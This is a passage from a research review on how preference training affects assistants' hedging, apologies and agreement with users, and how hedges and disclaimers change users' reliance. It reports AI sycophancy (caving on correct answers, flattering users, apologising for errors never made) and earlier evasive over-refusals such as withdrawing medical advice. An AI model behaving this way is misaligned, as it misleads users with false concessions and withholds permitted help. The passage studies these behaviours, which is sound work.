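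The GPT-3 comparison includes the fine-tuned model, so it gives clearer evidence of RLHF's effect than the Llama 2 comparison, which doesn't separate fine-tuning from RLHF. But the prompts mostly asked the models to say how certain they were, which made a plain answer less likely and left them choosing mainly between a hedge and a strengthener. In the preference data, raters chose hedged texts 8% less often than strengthened ones, so amplifying their preferences would shift the models towards strengtheners on these prompts. In ordinary conversation, where a plain answer is always available, the same preferences should reduce both hedges and strengtheners.

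A more recent study, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues' *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), counted hedges before and after preference training and found the opposite change. It used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4V, supplied the preference labels instead of people. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones (2,664 versus 1,794). After DPO on pairs labelled this way, the model hedged far more on three sets of test questions.

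| Test set | Hedges before DPO | Hedges after DPO | Answers with a hedge before | Answers with a hedge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 1,413 | 3,075 | 79% | 98% |
| Object HalBench | 441 | 1,046 | 77% | 100% |
| MMHal-Bench | 20 | 142 | 11% | 55% |

The change on MMHal-Bench is close to what the reweighting formula predicts. In the preference pairs, 60.6% of preferred answers and 55.5% of rejected ones contained at least one hedge. If hedges occur independently in the two answers, then in pairs where only one answer hedges, the hedged one is preferred about 55% of the time. At β = 10, a preference of that size would raise the share of hedged answers from 11% to about 50%, and the actual share was 55%. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the calculation assumes a value for β and ignores everything else that differed between the answers.

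Response length could account for part of the increase, because the table gives total hedges rather than hedges per word. The word list is also broad and includes "slightly" and "relatively", which often describe an object without expressing doubt. But "seems to be" and its variants, which are hedges in the ordinary sense, became 4.1 times as common.

Liang and colleagues also relabelled preference pairs using a score for how well each answer matched the image. Under those labels, preferred answers contained only 1.02 times as many hedges as rejected ones. The imbalance therefore came mostly from GPT-4V's preferences rather than from the answers it had to choose between.

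This preference for hedges is surprising, since human raters and AI judges of text tend to mark hedges down. Image descriptions may be different because their main fault is naming things that aren't there. If there is no dog in the picture, "there appears to be a dog" is a less blatant error than "there is a dog". In a separate test, Liang and colleagues reworded 96 answers without changing their claims about the image, and three newer AI judges raised their average scores by about 0.2 points. The rewording also added a stock opening and a filler sentence, so the hedges may not explain the whole increase.

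Preference training can also increase a model's agreement with the user. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) compared the stages of four open training pipelines, and in all four, the finished model agreed more with the user's stated view. The sharpest rise came at the DPO stage of OLMo 3.1 32B, where the effect of the user's view grew from +19 to +42. This links the rise to training on preference pairs, though not necessarily human ones, because developers can also build such pairs with AI models.

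Any comparison with a base model is also hard to interpret because the base model may not answer the question at all, so its hedges could belong to an imagined forum post or the middle of an essay. *The One-Word Census* points out that part of any change between the base model and the first fine-tuned version comes from learning to answer. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the same model after preference training avoids this problem, as long as the developer used the same prompts and didn't add safety or tool training at the same stage.

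None of these comparisons measures apologies, so the 10% and 55% in the worked example remain hypothetical. Liang and colleagues kept the candidate answers and training settings the same and changed only the rule for choosing the preferred answer, and this method would work well for studying apologies. A researcher could train one model on the original ratings and another on ratings balanced so that apologetic answers win half the time, then count the apologies in each model's answers.

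### What released models can and can't show

Most commercial developers don't publish their base models, so outsiders have to compare finished assistants with one another. Findeis and colleagues compared ten models with GPT-4o on 500 prompts, and three of the traits they measured are close to hedging. In the table, a positive number means the model showed the trait more than GPT-4o did. Each cell gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgement first and Claude Haiku 4.5's second.

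| Model | More confident | Admits limits or uncertainty more | More avoidant tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.00 / +0.13 | −0.02 / −0.02 | −0.01 / +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.07 / +0.16 | +0.02 / +0.04 | 0.00 / −0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.14 / +0.30 | +0.01 / −0.04 | −0.01 / −0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.20 / +0.29 | +0.02 / +0.07 | −0.01 / −0.14 |
| GPT-5 Chat | +0.13 / −0.18 | −0.01 / +0.10 | −0.01 / −0.15 |
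| GPT-5.1 Chat | −0.12 / +0.44 | −0.02 / +0.03 | +0.01 / +0.32 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | +0.01 / +0.22 | +0.02 / +0.20 | −0.02 / +0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.57 / +0.07 | −0.06 / −0.18 | −0.03 / −0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.41 / +0.39 | −0.05 / −0.15 | −0.03 / −0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.48 / +0.27 | −0.04 / −0.17 | −0.03 / −0.25 |

Both judges rated all three Gemini models as more confident, less avoidant and less inclined to admit limits than GPT-4o. The later Claude models also sounded more confident than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's models showed no steady trend, and the judges often disagreed about them. Claude Haiku rated GPT-5.3 Chat higher than GPT-4o both for confidence and for admitting limits, which is possible because an assistant can state most of an answer firmly and still flag the uncertain part.

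These differences can't be attributed to ratings, because the models also differ in many other ways. GPT-4o had itself been through preference training, so it can't stand in for a base model. More recent models are even harder to compare. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. The same name can also refer to different versions of a model. In September 2026, Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a less repetitive version under the same name.

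Wu and colleagues also warn against treating every frequent phrase as a habit. They define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation calls for. By that definition, opening every refusal with the same apology is probably a tic, but hedging often because the assistant gets many hard questions is not.

Meta released one version of Llama 4 Maverick to the public in April 2025, and an experimental version competed for votes on Chatbot Arena at around the same time. Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the prompts that the Arena version had answered, then compared the two sets of answers. On their strength scale, the Arena version scored +0.97 for verbosity, +0.95 for enthusiasm and +0.94 for personal pronouns.

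Arena's voters had much milder preferences in the 2024 data, with scores of +0.16 for verbosity and +0.03 for enthusiasm. Strong amplification would produce this combination of a weak preference and an almost total difference between models. It explains personal pronouns less well, because voters were nearly indifferent to them (−0.01). Pronouns may have spread with the enthusiastic tone, since training can spread any trait that tends to occur in high-scoring answers. But the comparison doesn't show how Meta trained the two versions, so Meta could also have written the livelier style into its example answers or instructions.

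Hedging and evasion barely differed between the two versions. The Arena version scored −0.03 for admitting limits or uncertainty and −0.07 for an avoidant tone. Both differences are in the direction voters favoured, but they are far smaller than the change in enthusiasm.

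## Why do assistants apologise and give way when a user objects?

When a user objects to an answer, the assistant may apologise, change the answer, do both or do neither. An apology alone doesn't change the answer, and changing the answer helps if it was wrong but hurts if it was right. Counting apologies or changed answers therefore can't show whether the assistant handled the objection well.

Assistants may give way for two main reasons. Raters may prefer assistants that concede, and training can then amplify that preference. The models may also be imitating people, since an accusation in human writing often draws an apology and a language model continues the text it is given. Both explanations can be true, because RLHF can only reweight replies that a model already produces.

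### When a user challenges an answer

In 2023, assistants gave way easily when users questioned their answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants questions with known answers and replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 said it had made a mistake on 42% of questions and changed its answer on 32%, while the figures for Claude 1.3 were 98% and 86%. Asked which country grew the most rice in 2020, GPT-4 correctly said China, then apologised and switched to India. In most cases, the assistants changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and the pattern was similar when they had said they were at least 95% confident.

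Both models admitted mistakes more often than they changed their answers. A more recent paper, *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), measures that gap directly in 32,340 replies by 14 models to scripted objections. A third of the replies (33%) contained an apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim unchanged, which is about one in five of all replies. Replies without an apology kept it 68% of the time, so an apology is only a weak sign that the answer has changed.

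Most of the apologies on factual questions were for nonexistent errors, since about 96% of the first answers were correct. In one example, a user doubts that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The model replies that the user is right, repeats that the Wall fell in 1989 and apologises for the error. A test that only checks the date would pass this reply, but a grading guide in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) would probably fail it. The guide allows a polite lead-in before a correction, but often counts "You are right" followed by a correction as sycophancy, because the agreement misleads the user.

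Models differ a lot in how often they give way when they apologise. When Grok 4.1, Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 72B apologised, they kept their original claim more than 85% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B conceded more often than they held firm. These differences didn't match differences in the models' general ability, so developers' training choices are a more likely cause.

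An objection can also lead a model to find its own mistake. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) used the same challenge as Sharma and colleagues on four small open models answering multiple-choice questions. When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens before its final answer, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%.

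Whether the challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is its accuracy before the challenge, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)·*c* − *a*·*k*

Qwen3-4B started at 66% accuracy. With the longer replies, it gained 0.34 × 43.2, or 14.7 points, from corrections and lost 0.66 × 13.6, or 9.0 points, from caving, a net gain of 5.7. The gains and losses cancel out when the starting accuracy *a* equals *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* is the correction rate and *k* is the caving rate. Here that is 76%. A model with the same rates that started at 90% would lose accuracy, on average, when users asked whether it was sure. Since assistants now answer most simple questions correctly, even a low rate of caving on those questions can lose more accuracy than corrections gain.

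Lee also recorded replies that conceded in words only. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its longer replies with an apology or a phrase such as "You're right", but abandoned only 20% of its right answers. Qwen3-4B never conceded verbally while keeping a right answer, yet it still abandoned 14% of its right answers. OLMo's tone makes it look far more submissive than Qwen, but the two abandoned right answers at fairly similar rates.

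On short factual questions, *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found that a bare "I think that's wrong" unsettled right answers but rarely corrected wrong ones. Telling Qwen2.5-7B the correct answer fixed 75 to 95% of the errors it had repeated when asked again. Lee's results may have been more encouraging because of the type of question, since a model can reason its way through four options but can't work out a name it never learned.

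Models are also more likely to give way to a wrong objection when it suggests a particular answer. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found that this raised the share of replies that adopted the user's position by 14 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of question. Moving a formatting instruction from the objection to the original question raised caving by 19 points in one small model and lowered it by 8 in another. Two tests of caving can therefore rank the same models differently because of details unrelated to sycophancy.

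*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, October 2026) tested 13 models as tutors on trusses, the frameworks of bars that engineering students learn to analyse. The student showed the model a correct solution, insisted it was wrong and asked where the mistake was. Depending on the model, tutors rejected the correct solution on 1.6% to 50% of the problems they had solved themselves. The leading models almost always defended the correct solution.

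In this test, the model judges a student's work rather than its own earlier answer. The student also says that friends, the professor and the answer key all got a different result, which might reasonably make a human tutor hesitate. Apostolakis and colleagues didn't ask about the same correct work in neutral words, so some of the rejections may come from a general tendency to find fault.

| Test | What the user does | What counts as giving way | Result |
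|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2023 | Doubts the answer without giving a reason | The answer changes, rightly or wrongly | 32–86% of questions |
| Alnasser and colleagues, 2026 | Makes one of six kinds of objection | The model drops or replaces its claim | 17% of replies on average |
| Lee, 2026, longer replies | Doubts the answer without giving a reason | The model abandons a right answer | 4–20% of right answers |
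| Apostolakis and colleagues, 2026 | Insists that correct work is wrong | The model rejects the work | 1.6–50% of problems it had solved |

The rows don't form a trend, because the tests use different models and measure different things, but they do show that giving way is no longer typical of all assistants. In the test by Alnasser and colleagues, GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in only 0.8% of replies (though it had also helped to write the questions), while an old 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

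### Ratings or imitation?

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, opened a new conversation with ChatGPT and asked it to apologise for advising a company to hire a giraffe as its chief executive. ChatGPT had never given this advice, but it apologised and said it had paid too much attention to the candidate's "commanding physical presence" and not enough to executive competence. It also apologised for a bad trade of a cow for three beans and for setting dinosaurs loose in Central Park.

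Shane compares these apologies to improv, in which performers accept whatever their partner says and build on it. The absurd examples are weak evidence of confusion, since Shane had asked for the apologies and a model that recognised the joke might play along in the same way. Stronger evidence comes from a more ordinary example, in which ChatGPT apologised for telling Shane to plant radishes too late, gave a plausible reason for the mistake and promised to tailor its advice better in future. It had no record of giving that advice, so the apology was not a report of anything it had done, and the promise could not affect its next conversation about radishes.

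If models concede simply because they are continuing a scene, they should do so even before training on ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer as objections escalated from simple doubt to a citation. Another, ELEPHANT, scored "social sycophancy" in personal advice, such as validating the user's emotions, avoiding direct guidance and accepting the user's premise. Each cell below gives the score in per cent for the base model, then after fine-tuning on example answers, then after preference training.

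| Model | Gives up a correct answer | Social sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

The base models gave up correct answers most often, and preference training reduced caving in two of the three models. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ratings created the habit. The base models' scores are less reliable than the later ones because base models often produce malformed replies, but the comparison between the second and third training stages doesn't use those scores. Across the study's three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

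Ratings may still have had an indirect influence. Frontier models that had already been through preference training wrote a large share of the example answers, so a small model that learns to imitate those answers may pick up habits that came from raters. Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three families' preference data, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. In OLMo 3.1 32B, a larger model related to one of these, agreement with users did rise most sharply at the preference stage.

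Evidence from larger models also supports the imitation account. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added false claims to questions that four frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic could answer correctly. The models followed these claims whoever made them. They followed an expert or a reference work more often than the user, and the user more often than an unidentified third party. When the researchers told the models that only a private grader would see the answer, the user's false belief moved the answers about as much as when the user could see them.

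That result counts against one version of the ratings explanation, in which the model agrees only when it predicts that the user will approve. But if training repeatedly rewarded agreement, the model could still agree out of habit when there is no user to please. The experiment also measured answers rather than apologies, and apologies may depend more on the audience.

If concession is part of a wider readiness to accept new information, removing it can also make an assistant reject valid corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%, but half of those suggestions were correct. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Counting only concessions makes Opus 5 look much better because it leaves out the many corrections that Opus 5 should have accepted but didn't.

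The direct evidence about ratings comes mostly from Sharma and colleagues. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF for 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater chose, although no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. In a separate test on common misconceptions, the reward model used for Claude 2 usually scored a correction with a good explanation higher than a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

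Sharma and colleagues then followed sycophancy through Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Biased feedback on users' work and repetition of users' mistakes both increased, but sycophancy was already present when this stage began. The study didn't measure whether the model gave way more often during training when asked "are you sure?" So there is evidence that raters rewarded agreement with users' stated views, but it is an inference that this also led models to apologise when challenged. Most likely, models learn to give way from human writing and example answers, and preference training then strengthens or weakens the tendency depending on what the developer rewards.

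### Why refusals used to begin with "I'm sorry"

The link to human ratings is much better documented for evasive refusals. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic describe collecting the HH-RLHF data from crowdworkers who chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. The crowdworkers picked the better reply for the helpfulness data, but for the harmlessness data they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, which the researchers then treated as the one to avoid.

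Data of this kind shows a model what not to say but contains few examples of how to decline well. A model can score highly on harmlessness by declining to engage with anything remotely sensitive. Early versions did roughly that, recommending therapy or professional help when users expressed any displeasure.

Later that year, another Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), attributed the evasiveness to crowdworkers rewarding evasive answers to harmful requests. After an objectionable question, a model could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers replaced human ratings of harmlessness with judgements by an AI model that followed written principles, and aimed for an assistant that would explain its objections instead of dodging the question. They told the people comparing the resulting models to prefer the less evasive answer if both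 were equally harmless.

This is about the clearest evidence available that ratings produced a conversational habit, because the developers could see both the ratings and the models. But it concerns evasion, and neither paper tests the words "I'm sorry" separately. The models could have learned to apologise from the evasive replies that raters chose, or from example answers and written rules that called for an apology.

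Li and colleagues found that the stock apology has almost vanished from refusals by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, though not from Qwen3-32B's. Traces of the older style also appear when users challenge advice. In one exchange collected by Alnasser and colleagues, a model suggests ibuprofen and similar drugs for migraines. When the user objects, it apologises for the confusion, says that as an AI language model it isn't authorised to give medical advice and sends the user to a professional. Across the 14 models, 57% of replies to challenges about health advice and 49% of those about legal advice deferred to an outside authority, compared with 6% for factual questions.

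The objection may not have caused most of those referrals, since Flathers and colleagues found that assistants often recommend a professional even when nobody has objected. A fair test would compare each reply with the model's first answer and count only the new referrals. The migraine example is different because the model also withdrew its advice, turning an answer into a refusal.

### Anger and distress

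People who are angry or upset often want something other than a correction, and soothing language may be right for them. It becomes a fault when the assistant offers it in place of needed help or uses it to endorse a false belief.

Stronger objections draw more apologies. Alnasser and colleagues wrote each objection at three strengths, ranging in one example from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". The share of replies with an apology rose from 22.5% for mild objections to 33.1% for medium ones and 42.4% for strong ones, but the models did not change their claims correspondingly more often. They seem to have apologised because of the objection's tone rather than its content, since the stronger versions made the same criticism. The researchers left out personal insults, however, so the experiment tests bluntness more than anger.

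In the stage-by-stage comparison by Yang and colleagues, models in all three families became much more likely to validate users' emotions and avoid direct guidance after fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training added little. The datasets that scored highest on the study's internal measure of sycophancy were all sets of example answers, and these tended to contain positive words such as "pleased" and "glad". Developers who choose warm example answers may therefore influence an assistant's soothing manner more than the people who rate its answers do.

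It isn't clear that raters prefer soothing language, because PRISM's and Community Alignment's raters disagreed about it. They were also comparing answers in a study, and someone in real distress might choose differently. Training can also produce soothing phrases without human raters. In *Constitutional AI*, where an AI model judged harmlessness, overtrained models added stock reassurance to most of their replies to provocative prompts, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". A small reward seems to have become a verbal habit there too, with an AI judge in place of human raters.

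The link between human ratings and de-escalating language is therefore an inference. These measurements also provide little evidence about long emotional conversations, because ELEPHANT scores one answer at a time and Alnasser and colleagues stopped after the reply to a single objection. Sympathy that helps in the first reply could become a problem by the fiftieth if the assistant has kept agreeing that everyone has wronged the user.

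### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. A conciliatory reply can evidently make a user angrier. For example, the easiest way to avoid friction with someone who is furious at a colleague is to agree that the colleague is terrible.

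The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, the assistant's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. In its first account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

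Sharma and colleagues' raters judged replies to somebody else's misconceptions, but a ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up may be judging a reply about their own belief, business plan or quarrel, so agreement appeals to them much more directly. In a comment reproduced in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper who has since left OpenAI, called including thumbs-up data at all "risky" because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

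OpenAI's account is the strongest real-world evidence that approval signals can make an assistant more agreeable, and it comes from the company that could inspect the training. But it isn't an experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results for a version trained without the thumbs data. Its claim about the primary reward is also partly counterevidence, since it means that one part of the reward was restraining sycophancy while another encouraged it. The account also doesn't report how often the model apologised or abandoned a correct answer when challenged, so it supports the ratings explanation more for flattery and emotional validation than for apology.

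OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reaction. If people tend to like being agreed with, a trial based on whether they like the model will miss the sycophancy that their feedback helped to create.

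## How do hedged answers change what users rely on?

To learn how hedges affect users, researchers measure reliance, which means acting on an answer without checking it. They do this because users may check an answer they like or follow one that irritates them. Researchers can observe reliance in users' behavior, whereas trust is usually self-reported.

### The Marvin game

Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine playing a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. Each question was about the capital of a country, such as Palau. The researchers chose capitals that were among the hardest on a quiz website, so that players would rarely know the answer. In the first version, each player saw 106 questions with only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...", and no city. Based on that phrase alone, they chose either to rely on Marvin or to look the answer up later.

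Players relied on strengtheners 89% of the time, on plain statements such as "The answer is" 86% of the time, and on hedges about 10% of the time. Plain statements therefore read as confident ones. Since models' answers rarely include a level of confidence unless someone asks for it, most of their ordinary answers, including wrong ones, will sound confident to users.

Players were divided on milder phrases. They relied on answers with "Maybe it's" 16% of the time, "I think it's" 44% and "I believe it's" 64%. A phrase like "I think it's" is a poor warning because only about half of the players treated it as one. With 25 players, each person accounts for four percentage points, so small gaps between phrases mean little.

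Three further versions, each with 25 new players, ran for 50 rounds with full answers and feedback after each decision. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. Marvin was wrong half the time, so players who always relied on it or always looked the answer up would total zero. To score higher, they had to use its phrasing to decide when to rely on it.

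| Version | Marvin's phrasing | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Strengtheners on right answers, hedges on wrong ones | 97% over all rounds |
| Overconfident | The same, except for five wrong answers with strengtheners in the first 20 rounds | 76% in the first 20 rounds, 86% afterwards |
| Underconfident | The same, except for five right answers with hedges in the first 20 rounds | 66% in the first 20 rounds, 98% afterwards |

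In the calibrated version, players at first relied on 94% of answers with strengtheners and 7% of answers with hedges. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% and 1%.

In the first 20 rounds of the overconfident version, players relied on 81% of the answers with strengtheners, although only 66% of these were right. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, which seems a little harsh. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking the answer up. Relying on an answer with a 66% chance of being right therefore earned 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, so players who couldn't tell which confident answers were wrong would have done best by relying on all of them.

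The lasting effect is more worrying, because early overconfidence seems to have made players too cautious later, while players who had met needless hedges recovered completely. Marvin's phrasing was perfectly calibrated in the last 30 rounds, so players could go wrong only by relying on a hedged answer or looking up a confident one. Players who had met overconfidence relied on 9% of hedged answers. If about half the answers were hedged, that explains only four or five of the 14 percentage points they lost. Most of their remaining mistakes must have come from looking up right answers they no longer trusted.

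Ordinary users would probably score lower than these figures. The researchers dropped the worst-performing 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't taking the task seriously, but this may also have removed some who honestly misread the phrases. Pay didn't depend on the score, so mistakes had no consequences for players outside the game.

### Hedges in other languages

All of Marvin's players lived in the United States. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, 2025) gave a similar task to bilingual people, who answered in English and in French, German, Japanese or Mandarin. They relied on plain statements even more than on statements with strengtheners.

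The same people were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than in English. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to say how certain it was, 59% of its expressions of certainty in Japanese were hedges, compared with about 4% in English. Japanese speakers' readiness to ignore hedges cancelled the protection the extra hedges might have given them. Hedging is a common default in Japanese, so a single hedge may carry less information. If so, an assistant that hedged constantly in English could lead its users to ignore hedges too, though the experiment doesn't test that.

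### "I'm not sure" or "it's not clear"?

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger, preregistered experiment that compared two ways of wording a hedge. The 404 participants were asked eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers were adapted from those of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of them were wrong.

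For one group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
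| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | not asked |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, almost entirely on questions the AI got wrong. With impersonal hedges, the changes were in the same direction but smaller and not statistically significant. Even with first-person hedges, people who saw the AI's wrong answers did much worse on those questions than people who never saw them.

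Compared with unhedged answers in the same group, however, impersonal hedges lowered agreement from 85% to 71%. First-person hedges lowered it only from 80% to 73%, a drop that could be due to chance. The first-person group was also more careful with unhedged answers. When one was wrong, they still answered the question correctly 44% of the time, against 33% in the impersonal group. First-person hedges seem to have made people warier of the whole system, and impersonal hedges of the particular answer.

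People's explanations fit this reading. About 21% of the first-person group blamed the AI's own limitations for its uncertainty, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often mentioned hard questions or conflicting sources. But the analysis that separated right from wrong answers was exploratory, so this reading still needs to be tested directly.

Hedges on right answers also had a cost. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised users' accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 when the AI was right. If the AI is right with probability *a* and hedges at random, then

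change in users' accuracy = (1 − *a*) · 15.2 − *a* · 11.7

This is positive only if *a* is below about 57%. The same calculation for first-person hedges gives a threshold of about 70%. These estimates are rough, but they show how much the benefit depended on the AI being wrong half the time. Zhou and colleagues also made Marvin wrong half the time. If an assistant is usually right, its hedges could do more harm than good unless they are mainly on its wrong answers.

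### Where the doubt appears

A hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that even when an answer marks its uncertain parts, users still have to decide which of them matter for their task.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three places to show uncertainty in an AI's answers, using 192 people and eight medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers, generated by GPT-4o-mini. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no sign of uncertainty.

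Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, perhaps because the other words looked more certain by contrast. Scores on reasoning steps didn't change agreement, but people who saw them checked less, clicking a link on 32% of questions compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores may have let people judge reliability without outside sources. However, none of the three displays improved accuracy.

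Highlighting had a different effect in Bo, Wan and Anderson's *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, people who received bad advice rejected it 62% of the time when uncertain words were highlighted in red and 44% when they weren't. They had already committed to an answer, so the highlighting may have given them a reason to keep it.

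Both experiments used scores or colours, so they provide little evidence about whether a hedge in words works better at the start of an answer or beside the doubtful claim.

### Do people ignore blanket disclaimers?

A blanket disclaimer puts the same warning on every answer, so users can't tell from it which answers are wrong, just as they can't from hedges placed at random. It could still help by reminding people to think. Bo and colleagues tested this by ending every piece of advice with a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information". On the logic questions, people with the disclaimer followed good advice slightly more often (71% against 66% without it) and bad advice less often (44% against 56%). The ratio of the two rates improved significantly on these questions but not on the estimation task.

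That is encouraging evidence for a measure that is easy to implement, but it comes from two logic questions in one short session. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see all the time. Their participants also had to answer before seeing any advice, which makes people think harder than they might in an ordinary chat.

Disclaimers had no reliable effect on how people used AI-written text in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). In the experiment, 669 people had AI write a paragraph expressing their political opinion. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up warning, for example that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, before editing the paragraph and again before choosing between it and one they had written themselves. They edited the AI's text no more often than people without a warning, and were just as likely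 to prefer it. They may have ignored the warning, or understood it and decided that the clearer writing was worth the distortion.

The position of a disclaimer may not matter much, but the evidence is poor. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people how much a disclaimer had influenced them and found no significant difference between small print, bold text and a banner at the top. People who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for the banner, so the question can't have measured influence well. A few participants took AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty, which would make the disclaimers counterproductive, but this finding rests on written comments.

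People seem to prefer advice to warnings. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 and had them highlight phrases they liked or disliked. "Verify the results" got about four likes for every dislike, compared with about 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes". Most respondents already knew that AI makes mistakes, and some wanted to know how to check an answer quickly.

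Among those who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes. The true figure may be lower, because in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64 to 72% of answers but clicked a link for only 31 to 35%. Some had apparently read only the titles of the links.

### Useful to users, unpopular with raters

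A hedge can help people and still put them off. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine points but lowered people's wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91. One participant called the AI "very non-committal" and didn't feel able to trust it. Bo and colleagues similarly found that people rated advice as less helpful when it came with a disclaimer or highlighting, even though the disclaimer had improved their decisions on the logic questions.

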